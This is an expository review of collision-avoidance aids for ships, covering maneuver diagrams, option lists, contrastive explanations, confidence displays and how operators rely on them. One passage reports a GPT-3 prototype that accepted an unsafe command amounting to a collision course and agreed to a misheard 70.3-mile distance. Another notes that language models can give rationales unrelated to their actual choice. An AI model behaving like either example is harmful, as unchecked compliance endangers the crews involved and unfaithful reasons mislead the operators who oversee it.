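In the crossing encounter, the smallest change of heading that gives half a mile of clearance is 3.4 degrees to port. This would be a bad manoeuvre because own ship would cross ahead of a ship it has to keep clear of, and the other crew would probably not notice such a small turn. The automatic mode ignores the COLREGs because Huang and colleagues leave the rules to the operator. In their own simulated crossing, the controller also proposed a turn to port when own ship was the give-way vessel.

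The controller carries out the manoeuvre marked by the asterisk unless the operator intervenes. The operator can override it by selecting another point outside the red area, and the ship follows that command. Selecting a point inside the red area sets off an alarm. When Huang and colleagues entered a starboard turn in the simulated crossing, the controller did not go back to its port turn, because port was no longer the smallest change once the ship had begun turning to starboard.

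An operator may also find a safe manoeuvre that the controller has missed. The controller simplifies its search by replacing the edge of the red area with a straight line, which discards some safe options. In a crowded encounter, it may find no safe manoeuvre even though the diagram still shows a gap.

Leaving the operator to apply the collision rules is risky when the ship acts unless the operator objects. An operator who reaches the screen late would find the ship already turning to port. Huang's thesis includes a mode that avoids port turns, and in another simulated crossing this mode proposed a turn of 21 degrees to starboard. Huang concedes that this simple rule suits a give-way ship but not a stand-on one. The diagram could instead use a second colour for commands that avoid a collision but conflict with the rules, so that the operator does not assume that every clear area is lawful.

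The edge of the red area also looks more definite than it is. At the safety distance Huang and colleagues used, 0.2 miles for an 88-metre ship, own ship's present course in the crossing encounter would not be red, because its CPA is 0.36 miles. A point just outside the edge looks as safe as one far from it. Huang addresses this in an earlier version of the display, which gives the CPA and TCPA of whichever velocity the operator selects.

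In another simulation, several ships, all running the system and sharing their predicted tracks, headed for the same point but stayed more than 0.2 miles apart. The slow-turning ships sometimes wavered between two headings because the edge of the red area shifted as the controller updated its model. All these demonstrations were computer simulations. They show that the controller can draw the diagram and follow a command selected on it. Huang and colleagues argue that operators can read the diagram easily, but they report no trial with navigators.

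### How fast the options disappear

Huang also uses the diagram to measure how much room for manoeuvre is left. The measure is the share of reachable velocities that lead to a collision:

$$\text{blocked share} = \frac{\text{area of reachable and dangerous velocities}}{\text{area of all reachable velocities}}$$

The blocked share rises as the ships approach because the cone widens and the ship has less time to reach a new course or speed. In one simulated crossing, the share was 0.22 with 254 seconds left before the collision and 0.97 with 86 seconds left. By then, only turns to port could still avoid the collision.

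The blocked share reflects how the other ships are arranged, which a list of CPAs does not show. Huang simulated three ships approaching first in a column and then from scattered directions, with each ship's CPA, TCPA and distance the same in both cases. The blocked share was 0.61 for the column, because a manoeuvre that cleared the nearest ship also cleared the others, and 0.93 for the scattered ships.

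The next table applies a simple version to the crossing encounter. It includes only course changes of up to 90 degrees, made instantly at 12 knots, and any pass within half a mile counts as dangerous.

| Start of the turn | Dangerous courses | Share of all turns blocked | Share of starboard turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3° to port to 21° to starboard | 14% | 24% |
| After 5 minutes | 5° to port to 32° to starboard | 21% | 36% |
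| After 10 minutes | 10° to port to 63° to starboard | 40% | 70% |
| After 12 minutes | 16° to port to 90° to starboard | 59% | 100% |

After 12 minutes, two-fifths of the options remain by the overall figure, but all of them are turns to port that take own ship across the target's bow. A count of the options that comply with the rules would be more useful to an operator.

Huang calls the blocked share a collision risk, and interprets 0.5 as a 50 per cent chance of collision for a ship that picks its manoeuvre at random. Operators don't pick manoeuvres at random, so a display should not present the share as a probability. Huang and colleagues also suggest that an operator could postpone the controller's manoeuvre until the share reaches 1. A give-way ship that waited that long would break Rule 16. The measure is more useful on a stand-on ship, whose crew need to know when their own chance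 to avoid a collision is running out.

### What navigators did with a list

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in which navigators tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), an advice tool from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM offers a short list of course or speed changes, with the primary suggestion highlighted and alternatives on neighbouring tiles. A "play ahead" function shows where the ships would go if own ship followed a suggestion and the others held their course and speed. If the navigator accepts a change of course, the autopilot can carry it out.

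Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, including seven final-year students, four instructors and two pilots. They worked in groups of three, with each navigator on the bridge of a different ship in the same encounter. The three scenarios combined crossing, overtaking and head-on meetings near land or other obstacles, in calm weather and good visibility. Each navigator sailed some scenarios with AIM and some without. The researchers set AIM to look for a CPA of at least half a mile and to start advising 24 minutes ahead.

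Before each run, and before AIM was available, the participants wrote down what they intended to do. Weber and colleagues could therefore distinguish agreement with the tool from its influence:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Participant's plan resembled the primary suggestion | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Participant's plan resembled the first alternative | 17 of 55 (31%) |
| Participant's plan resembled the second alternative | 5 of 43 (12%) |
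| AIM probably influenced the manoeuvre | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| AIM's influence was possible or unclear | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| AIM did not influence the manoeuvre | 16 of 29 (55%) |

The 73 per cent includes plans that participants had formed themselves for the same type of manoeuvre, made later and more sharply, so it does not measure how often they followed advice. The 11 cases in which a participant departed from the written plan and did what AIM had suggested are closer to such a measure, although a participant could have changed course because another ship did something unexpected. The study did not establish whether the 11 changes made the encounters safer.

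The participants liked the tool more than these figures might suggest. They found it easy to use, described it as a "co-pilot" and an "option generator", and particularly valued the play-ahead function. But *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15 of the 19 already had a positive or very positive attitude to such support before the experiment. The interviews were also held in groups, where one person's opinion can sway the others.

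Their objections were specific:

- Some alternatives included a full 360-degree turn, meant for emergencies. AIM did not label it as such, and some participants took it for an equally valid choice.
- On a stand-on ship, AIM suggested holding course for at least 15 minutes and then manoeuvring. Participants were confused to get any suggestion, although the later manoeuvre was a last resort in case the other ships failed to give way.
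- AIM considered each target's danger to own ship but not how the targets would have to avoid one another.
- It did not explain its suggestions well enough, and it ran on a separate screen.

Participants tended to dismiss the tool when a suggestion conflicted with their plan early in a run, and some called it potentially dangerous. They tolerated later disagreement better if the early suggestions matched their plan. But early agreement is an unreliable way to judge the suggestions, because it doesn't show whether the tool can correct an officer's bad plan.

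### The case for and against listing options

Alternatives are most useful when the operator knows something that the controller does not. Suppose a camera shows a small fishing boat to starboard that the controller has missed. If the screen shows only a 40-degree turn, the operator has to reject it and work out a replacement. If that takes three minutes, a 40-degree turn made then would give a passing distance of 0.91 miles instead of 1.21. If the screen also shows "slow to 5 knots", the operator can select it in seconds.

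A list of alternatives can also show how close the choice is. If two manoeuvres give nearly the same result, an operator who prefers the second-ranked one can choose it without suspecting a fault in the controller. If the proposed manoeuvre is far better than the others, the operator has a reason to hesitate before overriding it.

The main drawback of listing alternatives is that comparing them delays the turn, just as reading the controller's reasoning does. The delay matters most when the controller detects a target late. Weber and colleagues' participants expected to use AIM less in busy traffic, where they preferred to rely on the radar and the view from the window. This weakens the case for lists, because busy traffic is also where the obvious manoeuvre is most likely to be unavailable. However, an operator ashore has no window and might depend on the list more.

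A list can also lead people to take one of its options as a recommendation, and the misread 360-degree turn is direct evidence of this. AIM can add to the problem when no manoeuvre meets the chosen CPA, because it then lowers the limit until it finds one. It notifies the operator, but a display that lowered the limit without a clear warning would present the least bad option as an ordinary suggestion.

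A list of alternatives can also omit an available option, which an operator who chooses only from the list would not consider. In one scenario, the participant's ship was overtaking a second ship while a third approached head-on from 12 miles away. AIM's primary suggestion was to turn to port, although the head-on rule calls for a turn to starboard. Weber and colleagues note that the participant could also have slowed down and stayed behind the second ship, an option AIM did not suggest.

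Every suggestion also depended on the other ships holding their course and speed. The participants knew that real people were steering those ships, but still predicted the other ships' manoeuvres wrongly in 42 of 109 cases. They could usually keep their own plans with small adjustments, so a wrong prediction does not necessarily rule out an option. But if another ship turns after the controller calculates its list of options, the list may be out of date when the operator reads it.

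Neither study compared one route, a short list and a full diagram with the same navigators, so the choice between them has to rest on argument. A reasonable default is one clearly marked proposal and one alternative of a different kind, such as a change of speed if the proposal is a change of course. Similar manoeuvres, such as turns of 55 and 60 degrees, do not need separate entries. The full diagram can be one touch away for an operator who has time to use it or wants to check a manoeuvre that is not on the list. If no alternative meets the safety limit, the screen should display "no other safe option found" instead of an option that fails the limit.

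### What to put beside each option

An operator can compare options only if the display gives the same facts about each. For each manoeuvre, it should show the expected closest point of approach (CPA) and the side on which own ship will pass, the rule status (whether the manoeuvre fits own ship's duty), and the latest start (the last moment the manoeuvre can begin and still achieve the chosen passing distance).

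The table gives these facts for the crossing encounter. Distances are in nautical miles, and the limit is half a mile. The calculations assume that turns are instant but that slowing to 5 knots takes six minutes. The last column again assumes that the target's speed is uncertain by 2 knots.

| Option | Expected CPA | Rule status | Latest start | Chance of passing within half a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
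| 40° to starboard | 1.21 astern | Keeps clear | 7 minutes | 0.2% |
| 60° to starboard | 1.92 astern | Keeps clear | 10 minutes | under 0.1% |
| Slow to 5 knots | 0.95 astern | Keeps clear, but harder for the other crew to notice | 4 minutes | 11% |
| 10° to port | 0.78 ahead | Crosses ahead, which Rule 15 says to avoid | 10 minutes | 26% |

No single column is enough. The turn to port has one of the latest deadlines, so a list sorted by time remaining would put it near the top. Its expected CPA is not far below that of slowing down, but it is more than twice as likely to bring the ships within half a mile. This is because own ship would cross ahead of a target that might be faster than estimated.

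The screen should count down to each option's latest start time, then remove the option or change its colour when that time runs out. After five minutes, slowing down would no longer keep the ships half a mile apart, although the 40-degree turn still would. A label such as "7 minutes left" could encourage an operator to wait. "Passes at 1.21 miles if started now, 0.70 in 5 minutes" gives the same warning and shows how much closer the ships would pass after a delay.

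## Explaining why one manoeuvre was preferred to another

A table of options shows how the manoeuvres differ, but not which difference decided the controller's choice. In the crossing encounter, a 10-degree turn to port would pass 0.78 miles from the target, well outside the half-mile limit, and would add less time to the voyage than the 40-degree turn to starboard. An operator who asks why the controller chose starboard needs a reason that distinguishes the two turns, and "to avoid a collision" does not, because both turns would avoid one.

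### Why this rather than that

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). The philosopher Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the famine, but which one explains it depends on the foil.

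Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If a sprinter named Johnson took steroids, this explains why he beat Christie only if Christie took none. The same test gives the 40-degree turn a different reason for each foil:

- Rather than hold course: own ship would pass only 0.36 miles from the target.
- Rather than turn 10 degrees to port: own ship would cross ahead, which Rule 15 says to avoid.
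- Rather than slow to 5 knots: the other crew would find the change harder to notice.
- Rather than turn 60 degrees to starboard: own ship would go further off its route, and 40 degrees already clears the target by more than a mile.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and brought this work to software designers. Miller found that people usually have a foil in mind, an alternative that did not happen, even when they only ask "why?". They also expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they expect the speaker to take account of what they already know. A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), adds that explaining by contrast has a practical advantage, because the person or program answering needs to know only how what happened differs from the foil, not everything that led to it.

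Explaining why one manoeuvre was preferred to another suits an operator with a few minutes to decide, but the software has to work out which alternative the operator has in mind. A correct explanation of why the ship is turning at all won't help an officer who wants to know why it isn't turning to port.

### A planner that adds up costs

Jose and colleagues added contrastive explanations to a widely used kind of ship planner, simulation-based model predictive control. Each candidate manoeuvre adds a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would follow along the planned route. The planner simulates own ship's track for each candidate and predicts the tracks of the other ships. It then calculates a total cost for each candidate, follows the one with the lowest cost for five seconds and starts again.

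The total is the sum of seven costs. One is for collision risk. Two concern the COLREGs: one for breaking them and a "transition" cost for switching behaviour during an encounter. Two more are for departing from the autopilot's speed and course, and the last two are for changing the speed and course from their previous values. If *f* stands for any one of these costs and *τ* for a candidate, the planner chooses:

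$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_f f(\tau)$$

Because the total is a plain sum, the software can compare two manoeuvres cost by cost. For a foil *τ′*, the gain on each cost is:

$$g_f = f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)$$

The explanation uses only the cost with the largest gain. Jose and colleagues chose a single reason deliberately, to avoid overloading the operator.

The software compares the proposed manoeuvre with two alternatives. The first is the original route, which shows why the ship needs to manoeuvre at all. The second has a stated characteristic, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route. The software picks the candidate with that characteristic that has the lowest total cost, so it compares the proposal with the best port turn, for example. Jose and colleagues chose the characteristics themselves for the study.

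The table applies the method to the crossing encounter, with invented costs.

| Cost | 40° to starboard | 10° to port | Hold course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Departing from the planned course | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Changing the previous course | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Transition cost and both speed costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **29** | **56** | **90** |

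The planner chooses the turn to starboard. Compared with holding course, this turn scores 55 points better on collision risk and 30 better on the rules, so the software gives collision risk as the reason. A navigator can't interpret a 55-point gain, so the software translates the cost into the quantity behind it, and the screen could read "CPA 1.21 miles instead of 0.36". Compared with the port turn, the largest gain is the 30 points on the rules, which the software translates into a message with a rule number, such as "Complies with Rule 15; the port turn does not". It translates other costs into a speed or course offset.

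Yoshioka and Hashimoto subtract Q-values to explain a learned controller's choice in a similar way, but they compare the chosen manoeuvre only with going straight ahead. The second alternative that Jose and colleagues use lets the operator compare two ways of avoiding the same ship.

The software also prepares explanations before the ship has to act. It simulates own ship and the targets in five-second steps, running the planner on the predicted positions after each step, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It then explains that future decision. The operator can read the explanation while the ship is still on its original course, whereas reading one that arrived with the alert would delay the turn. This works only if the planner would have waited anyway, so it does not help in the crossing encounter, where own ship should turn at once. The prediction also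 becomes less reliable further ahead, and a turn by the target could make the explanation obsolete before the decision is due.

### Four officers, four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. The participants imagined they were supervising an 8-metre boat on a ferry route in calm conditions. Each watched videos of four encounters on a map display, with the explanations beside the videos. The map showed the proposed track, the alternative and the original route. Participants could pause and rewind before writing down whether they accepted or declined the manoeuvre.

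| Encounters | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Trials 1 and 2: one target, head-on or crossing | 4 in each | 0 in each |
| Trial 3: two targets, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Trial 4: two crossing targets; own ship gives way to one and stands on for the other | 3 | 1 |

In the third trial, the three officers who declined wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The screen already showed such a manoeuvre as the alternative. The officer who accepted said comparing the alternatives had helped.

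These refusals do not show that the explanations failed, because an officer can understand that the controller rejected a manoeuvre under a rule and still prefer that manoeuvre after agreeing it by radio with the other crews. But the planner compared only courses and speeds, and did not consider calling the other crews first. No explanation based on that comparison could address whether to call first, which was the question these officers cared about.

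After the trials, the participants gave six ratings from 0 (bad) to 10 (good), with 5 as neutral or uncertain.

| Question | Direction of the ratings |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for supervising the controller | Favourable |
| Usefulness for understanding its reasoning | Favourable |
| Usefulness of an alternative besides the original route | Favourable |
| Whether the information was enough for a decision | Uncertain |
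| Effect on the ability to react quickly | Unfavourable; more workload |
| Overall preference for such explanations | Favourable |

The uncertainty in the fourth rating may come partly from the display, which lacked the radar plotting tools, electronic chart functions and camera view that a navigator would expect. Comments on workload depended on the encounter. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first trial because the track was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. A third comment was that explanations might help most on large ships, where the slow response makes a poor choice harder to undo.

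Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. They also suggested alternatives with different CPAs and TCPAs. One said that speed reductions were unnecessary as alternatives because officers rarely slow down to avoid another ship. This is a reason not to always offer a change of speed as the alternative to a proposed turn, although Rule 8 still requires a ship to slow down if necessary.

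Jose and colleagues caution that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the explanations, an effect that tends to fade. Four participants are also too few to estimate how often officers would accept a manoeuvre. Every trial included explanations, so the study cannot show whether the officers would have decided differently with only the tracks on the screen. It suggests only that experienced officers could follow this kind of reason and mostly liked having it, and it did not test whether the reasons helped them catch a bad manoeuvre.

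### The half of the comparison that is missing

The method displays only one criterion, drawn from those on which the chosen manoeuvre is better. In the worked example, the operator learns that the starboard turn complies with Rule 15 but not that the port turn would be quicker. The port turn would save about five minutes if own ship returned to its track at the angle at which it left. Lipton acknowledges that his account leaves open questions about differences that work against each other, and almost every choice between manoeuvres involves such differences.

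*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for explaining why a robot chose one plan over another. The robot had to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people. For each of these aims, the software looks for another plan that does better on it, and accepts only plans that cannot improve on one aim without getting worse on another. It then uses a text template to state what the robot would gain from the other plan, what it would lose, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For the crossing encounter, the explanation might read: "A 10-degree turn to port would save five minutes. However, own ship would cross ahead of the target, contrary to Rule 15, and pass at 0.78 miles instead of 1.21."

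In one experiment, participants judged whether a robot's plan was the best one for a user with particular priorities. They judged more accurately and were more confident in their answers when given explanations of the plan. An operator makes a similar judgement when checking whether a controller's priorities are right, but has less time to think than someone assessing a robot in a corridor.

The missing half matters most when the costs themselves are wrong. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for breaking the COLREGs at 2 instead of 30. The port turn now has a total of 28, the starboard turn still has 29, and holding course has 62. The controller therefore proposes to turn to port across the target's bow. Jose and colleagues' method would produce two explanations for this:

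- Compared with the original route: "CPA 0.78 miles instead of 0.36".
- Compared with the starboard turn: "10 degrees off the planned course instead of 40".

Both statements are true, and neither reveals the fault. The second would sound especially reasonable to an operator worried about delay. A two-sided explanation would add that the port turn passes 0.43 miles closer to the target and ahead of it, and an officer would probably object immediately. It would still omit anything the system left out of its calculation, such as a fishing boat that the sensors have not detected.

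Designers' settings can also affect the reason given for a sound choice. If every collision penalty in the original table were three times as large, the controller would still turn 40 degrees to starboard. But the starboard turn's advantage over the port turn would be 45 points on collision risk and 30 on the rules, so the explanation would change from "Complies with Rule 15" to "CPA 1.21 miles instead of 0.78". Stating the reason in miles and rule numbers makes it readable, but does not remove the penalties' effect on which reason the operator sees.

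### Reasons with confidence

Jose and colleagues assumed that the controller had the targets' exact positions, and every target in the trials kept a straight course. Their explanations would therefore be the same whether the radar had followed a track for ten minutes or had just acquired it. An operator would learn why the controller chose the turn but not how reliable the target data behind that choice were.

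Adding confidence would considerably change some comparisons. "CPA 1.21 miles instead of 0.78" understates the advantage of the starboard turn if the target's speed is uncertain by 2 knots, as in the earlier examples. Both distances exceed the half-mile limit, but the port turn has a 26 per cent chance of passing inside that limit and the starboard turn only 0.2 per cent.

The chance of a close pass is more informative than the chance that one turn passes wider than the other, but a designer could easily report the second by mistake. The starboard turn passes wider only if the target makes more than about 8.7 knots, which has a 74 per cent chance. Reporting "74 per cent confident that starboard passes wider" makes the choice sound doubtful, even though both turns pass well clear if the target is a little slower than that, and the difference between them hardly matters.

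According to Miller's survey, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations, and a statistic satisfies them only when a cause accompanies it. The display should therefore pair the probability with its cause: "Port turn: 26 per cent chance of passing within half a mile, because own ship crosses ahead and the target may be faster than estimated." The probability is still needed because an operator also has to decide whether to rely on the controller, and a cause alone does not tell them how likely the turn is to fail.

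A planner could also test how sensitive its choice is to uncertainty about the target's motion. It could sample many possible speeds and headings for the target, run again for each, and count how often it chooses the same manoeuvre. If it nearly always does, more tracking is unlikely to change the decision. If the choice often changes, the display could show which measurement is responsible, so that the operator knows what to check. Like the invented example, this proposal is based on the planner's structure, and navigators have not tried it.

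### Always on, or on request

The officers in Jose and colleagues' study disagreed about when explanations should appear. Since simple encounters seemed to need no explanation, the researchers suggest providing them on request. This would keep the screen clear and save the operator from reading what the track already shows.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends brief text that the operator can expand, with the most important cues drawn on the camera picture. The recommendation is based on five test sessions with a small vessel in a harbour. Operators in a remote operations centre watched the vessel respond to a flag that signals divers in the water, and then took over. They preferred short phrases to dense text, and did not like dividing their attention between the map and the camera view. The sessions covered only this scenario,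 and the researchers call their findings formative.

In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues present a system that explains its recommendations to officers on board. It encodes the COLREGs as logical rules. Officers can choose a summary, a detailed explanation or a list of the facts that triggered the recommendation, and they can explore "what if" scenarios. With suitable settings and complete data, the system correctly identified all 101 encounters in a standard set of tests, but the researchers assessed its explanations only qualitatively.

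In one of their published samples, the list of facts places own ship on the target's port side, so own ship has the target to starboard and must give way. The detailed explanation instead places the target on own ship's port side, which would make own ship the stand-on vessel, yet it cites Rule 15 as the reason to give way. The recommendation fits the listed facts, but the explanation contradicts them. A badly written template can therefore mislead an operator even when the system's reasoning is fully traceable.

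A more general weakness of explanations on request is that an operator who suspects nothing will not ask for one. In the example with the wrong penalty, the operator most in need of the comparison is the one who glances at the track, sees that it clears the target and moves on to another ship. Permanently displayed explanations avoid this, but an operator who has read "Complies with Rule 15" forty times will probably stop reading it.

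As a compromise, the software could always show one short reason and automatically open the full comparison when the proposed manoeuvre both passes closer than a known alternative and fits the rules less well. The wrongly weighted port turn would meet this condition, because the software would compare passing distances and fit with the rules directly instead of relying on the faulty penalties. The software could also open the comparison when two or more targets restrict the turn, since the officers expected explanations to help in that situation. Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other on the same group of navigators.

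### Putting questions to the controller

Conversation seems a natural way to let operators choose their own foil, and Jose and colleagues suggest it as a next step. The closest maritime experiments involved communication with other ships and shore stations rather than with operators. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024) designed an interface that let these parties question an autonomous ship in ordinary language. In a ship simulator, it gave coherent answers, but participants found it less trustworthy than a human officer. The researchers attribute this partly to wrong answers, which occurred because the interface was not connected to an autonomy system, and partly to its flat speech and apparent inability to collaborate.

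*Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) tested an earlier prototype, which used the language model GPT-3, with seven ship officers and two operators of vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping from the shore. One officer asked why the autonomous ship had suddenly turned west. However he phrased the question, the prototype replied that the ship was avoiding a collision. He understood the turn only after asking for the destination and learning that the ship was continuing west to Rotterdam. The destination explained why the ship had gone west rather than somewhere else, which the repeated reply could not do because it would have fitted almost any manoeuvre.

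The prototype also accepted instructions far too readily. Another officer told it to change course and increase to maximum speed, and it accepted. He then remarked that he had just told it to crash into him. When the speech recognition turned a requested CPA of 0.3 miles into 70.3, the prototype agreed to keep 70.3 miles away. GPT-3 is an old model, and current ones would handle these conversations much better. But without access to the planner's costs, even a more fluent model could only guess at the reasons for a turn, and its guesses would be harder to recognise as guesses.

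For an operator, it is safer to use the language model only for language. If the operator asks "why not slow down?", the model would turn the question into the characteristic "reduced speed". The planner would then find the best slower candidate, and the answer would come from how it differs from the chosen manoeuvre in costs, distances and probabilities. The Fraunhofer CML voice assistant for ships' bridges is similarly cautious with commands, repeating each instruction back and checking it against the situation before carrying it out. The check is the more important safeguard, because repetition alone did not stop the prototype from promising 70.3 miles.

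Newer systems use language models to help make the decision. *CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, 2026) uses one to make collision-avoidance decisions under the COLREGs. Christensen and colleagues' system gives a model a camera image with numbered tracks, and the model picks one and adds a brief rationale. The model can consider things that an additive planner does not, such as the meaning of a diver's flag. If it mistakes the flag for a buoy, an operator watching the same image may notice the error in the rationale. However, a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, whereas an additive planner's reason comes from the numbers that determined the choice. The model used on the water also took about 30 seconds to respond, though others in the tests took less than 10.

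The officers in Jose and colleagues' third trial wanted to speak to the other crews, and doing so might have changed the result. SWZ|Maritime (2025) reported the start of a programme to develop a language system that lets uncrewed vessels talk to other ships, with trials planned around Plymouth and Portsmouth. If a controller agrees a manoeuvre by radio, the agreement becomes part of the reason for that manoeuvre. The operator would need to see who agreed to what, for example "Turning to port: both ships confirmed by radio", and which rule the agreement sets aside. None of the seven costs in Jose and colleagues' planner could produce that explanation.

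## Showing confidence and what it does to reliance

An operator who knows why the controller proposed the 40-degree turn still has to decide whether to let the turn go ahead. Acting on an automated proposal is called reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the operator accepts good proposals and overrides bad ones. Accepting a bad proposal is overuse, which many researchers call misuse, and rejecting a good one is disuse.

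Experiments therefore need to measure both correct acceptance, the share of good proposals that people accept, and correct rejection, the share of bad proposals that they reject. Neither is enough alone, because someone who accepts everything scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people judged hostile intent with the help of an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time. They agreed with it on 87 per cent of trials, matching its accuracy, but they also agreed with 71 per cent of its wrong answers.

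Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour that they can count. Trust can change without a matching change in reliance. In the same experiment, participants who saw an explanation rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for those who didn't, but the two groups followed the aid about equally often. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports correlations between trust and compliance of 0.45 to 0.67, so differences in trust accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in how often people followed advice. It also cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changing an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as it affected reliance. A survey in which navigators say they trust a confidence display is therefore weak evidence about when they would take over.

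### When to take over

Suppose the controller states a calibrated probability *c* that its manoeuvre is good, and the operator has no other information about it. Let *L* be the loss from letting a bad manoeuvre run, and *K* the loss from a needless takeover, such as delay or a worse turn. If the operator lets the manoeuvre run, the expected loss is (1 − *c*)*L*. If the operator takes over and this always works, the expected loss is *cK*. Taking over is better when *cK* is less than (1 − *c*)*L*, which gives:

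$$c < \frac{L}{L+K}$$

If *L* is 20 times *K*, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. An operator should then take over from a controller whose confidence in its manoeuvre is 90 per cent, although that figure sounds reassuring.

A takeover can also fail, because the operator acts too late or chooses a manoeuvre that is no better. If it rescues a bad situation with probability *s*, the threshold becomes:

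$$c < \frac{sL}{sL+K}$$

If *s* is one half and *L* is still 20 times *K*, the threshold falls to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. At 93 per cent confidence, an officer on the bridge whose takeovers always work should step in, but an operator ashore whose takeovers work half the time should not.

The threshold also depends on which outcome the confidence refers to. If a pass inside half a mile is 20 times as bad as a needless takeover, the threshold is 95 per cent, and the 40-degree turn's 99.8 per cent chance of avoiding such a pass is high enough. A pass between half a mile and a mile is much less serious. If it is only twice as bad as a needless takeover, its threshold is 67 per cent, and the turn's 86 per cent chance of passing more than a mile apart is high enough too. An operator who compared the 86 per cent with the 95 per cent threshold would stop a good turn. Slowing to 5 knots has an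 89 per cent chance of keeping the ships half a mile apart, which is below the threshold for that distance even if takeovers work only half the time.

Operators can also check before deciding, for example by looking at the camera or calling the other ship. Suppose a check always settles whether the manoeuvre is good, and is a fifth as bad as a needless takeover. If *L* is 20 times *K*, checking is then better than both letting the manoeuvre run and taking over immediately whenever confidence is between 20 and 99 per cent. Real checks are less conclusive and take time, so the true range is narrower. Still, the calculation suggests that a confidence display would be most useful for showing operators when to check and what to check.

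### The closest test on ships

No published experiment appears to have varied the confidence that a ship's controller displays to working navigators. Van de Merwe and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues tested navigators, but with other kinds of information. The closest test is the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, in which 56 psychology students took part online. *When Transparency Fails* describes the same experiment in less detail.

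Each student steered a ship past one other in 40 short scenarios. An aid called Caskade advised turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student then had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose. Half the students also saw a percentage, which the instructions defined as Caskade's confidence that its manoeuvre was the best for safety, efficiency and the collision rules. The researchers made the aid less confident and less reliable in the harder encounters:

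| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Turn advice that was correct | Advice that students followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Showing the percentage had no detectable effect. Students who saw it followed 75 per cent of the turn advice, and those who didn't followed 72 per cent. For wrong advice, the figures were 61 and 51 per cent. That increase would be harmful if real, but it could easily be chance. Passing distances and trust did not differ significantly either.

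This is weaker evidence against confidence displays than it seems, because the percentages were poorly calibrated. The aid's accuracy varied by 41 points between easy and hard encounters, while its displayed confidence varied by 15 points at most. A student who saw "78%" had no way of knowing that advice with that number was always right. The students also received a score after every trial and may have learned from it which encounters the aid handled badly. Navigators would know much more about the task and might use the number differently.

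Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment suggests that some information works better when given before the task than during it. They told 72 students in advance that Caskade took the collision rules into account. The students followed 72 per cent of its correct turn advice, compared with 66 per cent of turn advice in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. Both the aid and the instructions had changed, so this comparison can't show that the instructions alone caused the improvement.

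### Pilots and ice

The best result for displayed confidence comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw its continually updated confidence.

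The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Because they were professionals who had to fly an aircraft while deciding, they are a closer match for a ship's operator than students at a desk.

The display led pilots to reject some correct advice. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reviews this experiment, many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This strategy was crude but sensible, because the aid was right on only 25 per cent of trials when its confidence was low, compared with 89 per cent when it was high.

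### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports a new experiment, in which the confidence label was much better calibrated than Caskade's. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, taking up to 25 seconds per mission to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled its confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students learned in training that the aid was right 60 per cent of the time when "somewhat" confident and 90 per cent when "highly" confident, which exactly matched its accuracy in the experiment.

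| | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Time for a correct decision | Workload (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without the label | 88% | 73% | 11.3 s | 4.4 |
| Students with the label | 89% | 72% | 11.1 s | 4.3 |
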